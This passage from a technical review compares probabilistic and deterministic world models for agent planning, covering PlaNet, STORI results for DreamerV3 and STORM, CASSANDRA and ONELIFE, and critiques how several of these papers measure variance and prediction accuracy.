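They offer two tentative explanations. The tasks may look random to the agent because it cannot fully observe the starting state, in which case a probabilistic model would help by representing uncertainty better. Alternatively, noise in the rollouts may act as a form of regularisation, making the planner prefer actions that still work if something goes slightly wrong.

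In the paper, the same planner solved all six tasks when it used the exact simulator, a deterministic model that starts from the true state. PlaNet's scores were within 7% of the simulator's or higher on four tasks, and about 15% lower on the other two. So the tasks do not require a random model if the predictions are accurate and the starting state is known. PlaNet's random part must make up for hidden information, errors in the model or difficulties in training. Running the trained model without sampling would show whether the noise helps during planning or only during training.

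PlaNet's result does not hold for every model that plans from images. The deterministic DINO-WM solved over 90% of the PushT and maze problems in the tests described earlier. DINO-WM uses an image encoder trained in advance, whereas PlaNet learns everything from the agent's own experience. But a stochastic model did better in the 2026 kitchen tests by Feng and colleagues, where the fridge was often at least partly hidden at the start. Without an exploration bonus, it succeeded in 71.7% of attempts, compared with 45.0% for the deterministic LeWM.

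*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) compares models on a robot that senses its surroundings with 32 laser beams. The robot has to cross a simulated arena 10 m wide, past eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. The researchers trained four models on the same 200 episodes:

- a physics model with a learned correction,
- a learned network without built-in physics,
- a recurrent state-space model like PlaNet's,
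- an ensemble of three networks.

The planner compared 50 action sequences of ten steps at each decision. The three single models led to statistically equivalent rewards, even though the prediction errors in the study varied by a factor of two. Rewards counted as equivalent if they were within 1.0 of each other, a generous margin when the state-space model's average reward was about −2. The ensemble predicted more accurately than the single learned network but led to worse plans, by a little over half a standard deviation, a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

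### When chance is real

Probabilistic models should help most where events are truly random. The clearest case so far is the puzzle *2048*, where Stochastic MuZero strongly outperformed its deterministic predecessor, MuZero.

In 2018, Chua and colleagues also added random noise to the actions of simulated robots, with a standard deviation of up to 20% of each action's range. Probabilistic ensembles performed better and more consistently than deterministic ones. On the cart-and-pole task with 10% noise, an agent generally needed both a probabilistic ensemble and a planner that used the predicted spread to perform consistently. These results are better evidence for using uncertainty in planning than the noise-free tests, where discarding the spread made little difference. But the noise also entered the training data, and a network that predicts a variance is less likely to overfit noisy data,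 so part of the gain may come from better training rather than better planning.

The newer benchmark STORI adds chance to Atari games. In 2025, Barsainyan and colleagues used it to test DreamerV3 and STORM, a world model that combines a transformer with a random latent state. Each agent played the ordinary game and a version with an added random event. The scores are averages over three training runs.

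| Game | Random event | DreamerV3, ordinary | DreamerV3, random | STORM, ordinary | STORM, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 25% of hits leave the block intact | 60.7 | 13.8 | 24.2 | 16.4 |
| Boxing | Fighters swap colours (0.1% chance per step) | 84.2 | 43.0 | 86.2 | 54.7 |
| Gopher | 30% of attempts to fill a hole fail | 3,235 | 11,334 | 3,812 | 951 |
| BankHeist | Car jumps to another city (0.1% chance per step) | 562 | 664 | 1,016 | 468 |

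An agent's score can fall even if its model is good. If a quarter of the hits in Breakout destroy nothing, an agent that plays as well as before will lose about a quarter of its points. That alone would lower STORM's score from 24.2 to about 18, close to its actual 16.4. DreamerV3 lost much more, but its results on the ordinary game had a standard deviation of 42 across runs, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Its unusually high average on Gopher had a standard deviation of 14,761, and Barsainyan and colleagues suspect that it exploited a quirk of the altered game. They tested no deterministic model, so we cannot tell from these scores whether one would have done worse.

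### A variance that may not be a variance

Barsainyan and colleagues also tried to measure the models' uncertainty directly. They repeated a single action for 1,000 steps in BankHeist, with and without the random jumps between cities. With the jumps, the variance of the game's states was 299 higher in the DreamerV3 test and 324 higher in the STORM test, but the variance of the models' predictions was only 0.005 and 0.012 higher, respectively.

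The paper concludes that the models underestimate the variance by "300×", but about 300 is the difference between the true and predicted variances, not their ratio. The true increase divided by the predicted one is about 64,000 for DreamerV3 and 27,000 for STORM.

Even those ratios may be meaningless, because the paper does not explain how it calculated either variance. The game's variance may measure how much the states differed over the whole run, while the model's measures its uncertainty about the next step. Suppose one jump, halfway through the run, changes the state by a distance d. The variance over the run is then d²/4. But the chance of a jump at any one step is 0.001, so a perfect one-step forecast has a variance of about d²/1,000, which is 250 times smaller. If the two variances do differ in this way, the correct increase would be about 1.2 for DreamerV3 and 1.3 for STORM, and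 the models would still be underestimating it by factors of roughly 250 and 100.

A difference in units could explain the apparent underestimation. Game images usually store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, while networks of this kind usually work on a scale from 0 to 1. If the paper measured the game on the first scale and the predictions on the second, the predicted variances must be multiplied by 255², or 65,025, to be comparable. DreamerV3's increase then becomes 302, very close to the true 299, and STORM's becomes 791, more than twice the true 324. This is a conjecture, but it shows that the published numbers are compatible with no underestimation.

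The number of random events was also small. With a 0.1% chance per step, a run of 1,000 steps contains one jump on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. A sound calibration test would restart the game many times from the same state and compare the spread of real outcomes with that of the model's samples, in the same units.

### World models written as programs

Some world models are programs that a language model writes. *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) divides such a model into two parts. Ordinary code handles predictable effects, such as the money spent on a new oven. A Bayesian network, which is a graph of which quantities depend on which, handles random quantities, such as the number of customers. The language model proposes graphs from a written description of the business, and a search then adjusts them to fit recorded data. For each random quantity,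 a small neural network predicts a distribution.

The researchers tested the full system on a simulated coffee shop, where an agent sets prices and buys stock for 50 days. They compared it with three versions with different graphs. Every version was probabilistic and used the exact simulator for the predictable effects.

| Dependencies between random quantities | Final budget | Typical error in predicted money |
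|---|---|---|
| Learned, with the language model's help | 9,951 | 128.8 |
| None | 4,853 | 126.1 |
| Learned from a random starting graph | 1,670 | 127.3 |
| Arbitrary chain | 988 | 133.2 |

The versions predicted money about equally well, yet the best one finished with ten times the budget of the worst. Measuring the error in each quantity separately does not test whether a model combines them correctly. Suppose coffee and cakes each bring in either 0 or 100 a day, with equal probability, and the shop closes if it cannot pay a rent of 50. Both incomes are zero on 25% of days if they are independent, but on 50% of days if they rise and fall together. In the second case, a model that assumes independence can predict the right probabilities for each income and still underestimate the risk of closure by half.

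In a harder simulation, agents ran an amusement park. The full system survived all 50 days in about 95% of runs, compared with 29% for the version that treated the random quantities as independent. WALL-E, an earlier system in which a language model predicts the next state, survived in 27% of runs with the same kind of tree search. Each prediction took WALL-E 222 seconds and the full system 11. With about an hour for each decision, WALL-E could make roughly 16 predictions and the full system 340, so the gap in survival between them reflects speed as well as accuracy. These experiments show that a planner needs the right joint distribution, but they do not compare a probabilistic model with an otherwise identical deterministic one.

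Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, come closer to that comparison, but only for prediction. Their system, ONELIFE, learns the rules of a survival game from a single episode. A language model writes many small laws, such as one for how zombies move, and each law gives probabilities for part of the next state. The system combines the laws that apply to a quantity by

p(v) ∝ φ₁(v)^θ₁ × φ₂(v)^θ₂ × …,

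where φᵢ(v) is the probability that law i gives to the value v, and θᵢ is a weight learned from the episode. A weight near zero removes a bad law.

In one test, each model had to pick the true next state from between 7 and 11 candidates. ONELIFE ranked it first 18.7% of the time, compared with 8.5% for random guessing and 0% for WorldCoder, which writes a deterministic program. If a deterministic program gets a single detail wrong, such as a zombie's random step, it rules out the true state. The test therefore penalises deterministic programs heavily, even for details that a planner might not need.

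Khan and colleagues tested planning by writing two plans for each of three situations and checking whether ONELIFE ranked the better one higher. It did so all three times, which would happen one time in eight by guessing. In two of the situations, the better plan followed from fixed rules: mining stone requires a pickaxe, and reusing a crafting table saves wood. A deterministic program with those rules could also have ranked these plans correctly, but the researchers did not run this test on WorldCoder.

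*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (July 2026) compares planners when the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge instead of chance. A simulated robot starts with an incomplete model of its world and adds hypotheses to fill the gaps. Planners that tracked how uncertain the hypotheses were succeeded more often, and by more efficient routes, than planners that treated the hypotheses as facts. This held for both a planner based on a language model and a conventional one that searches through formal rules.
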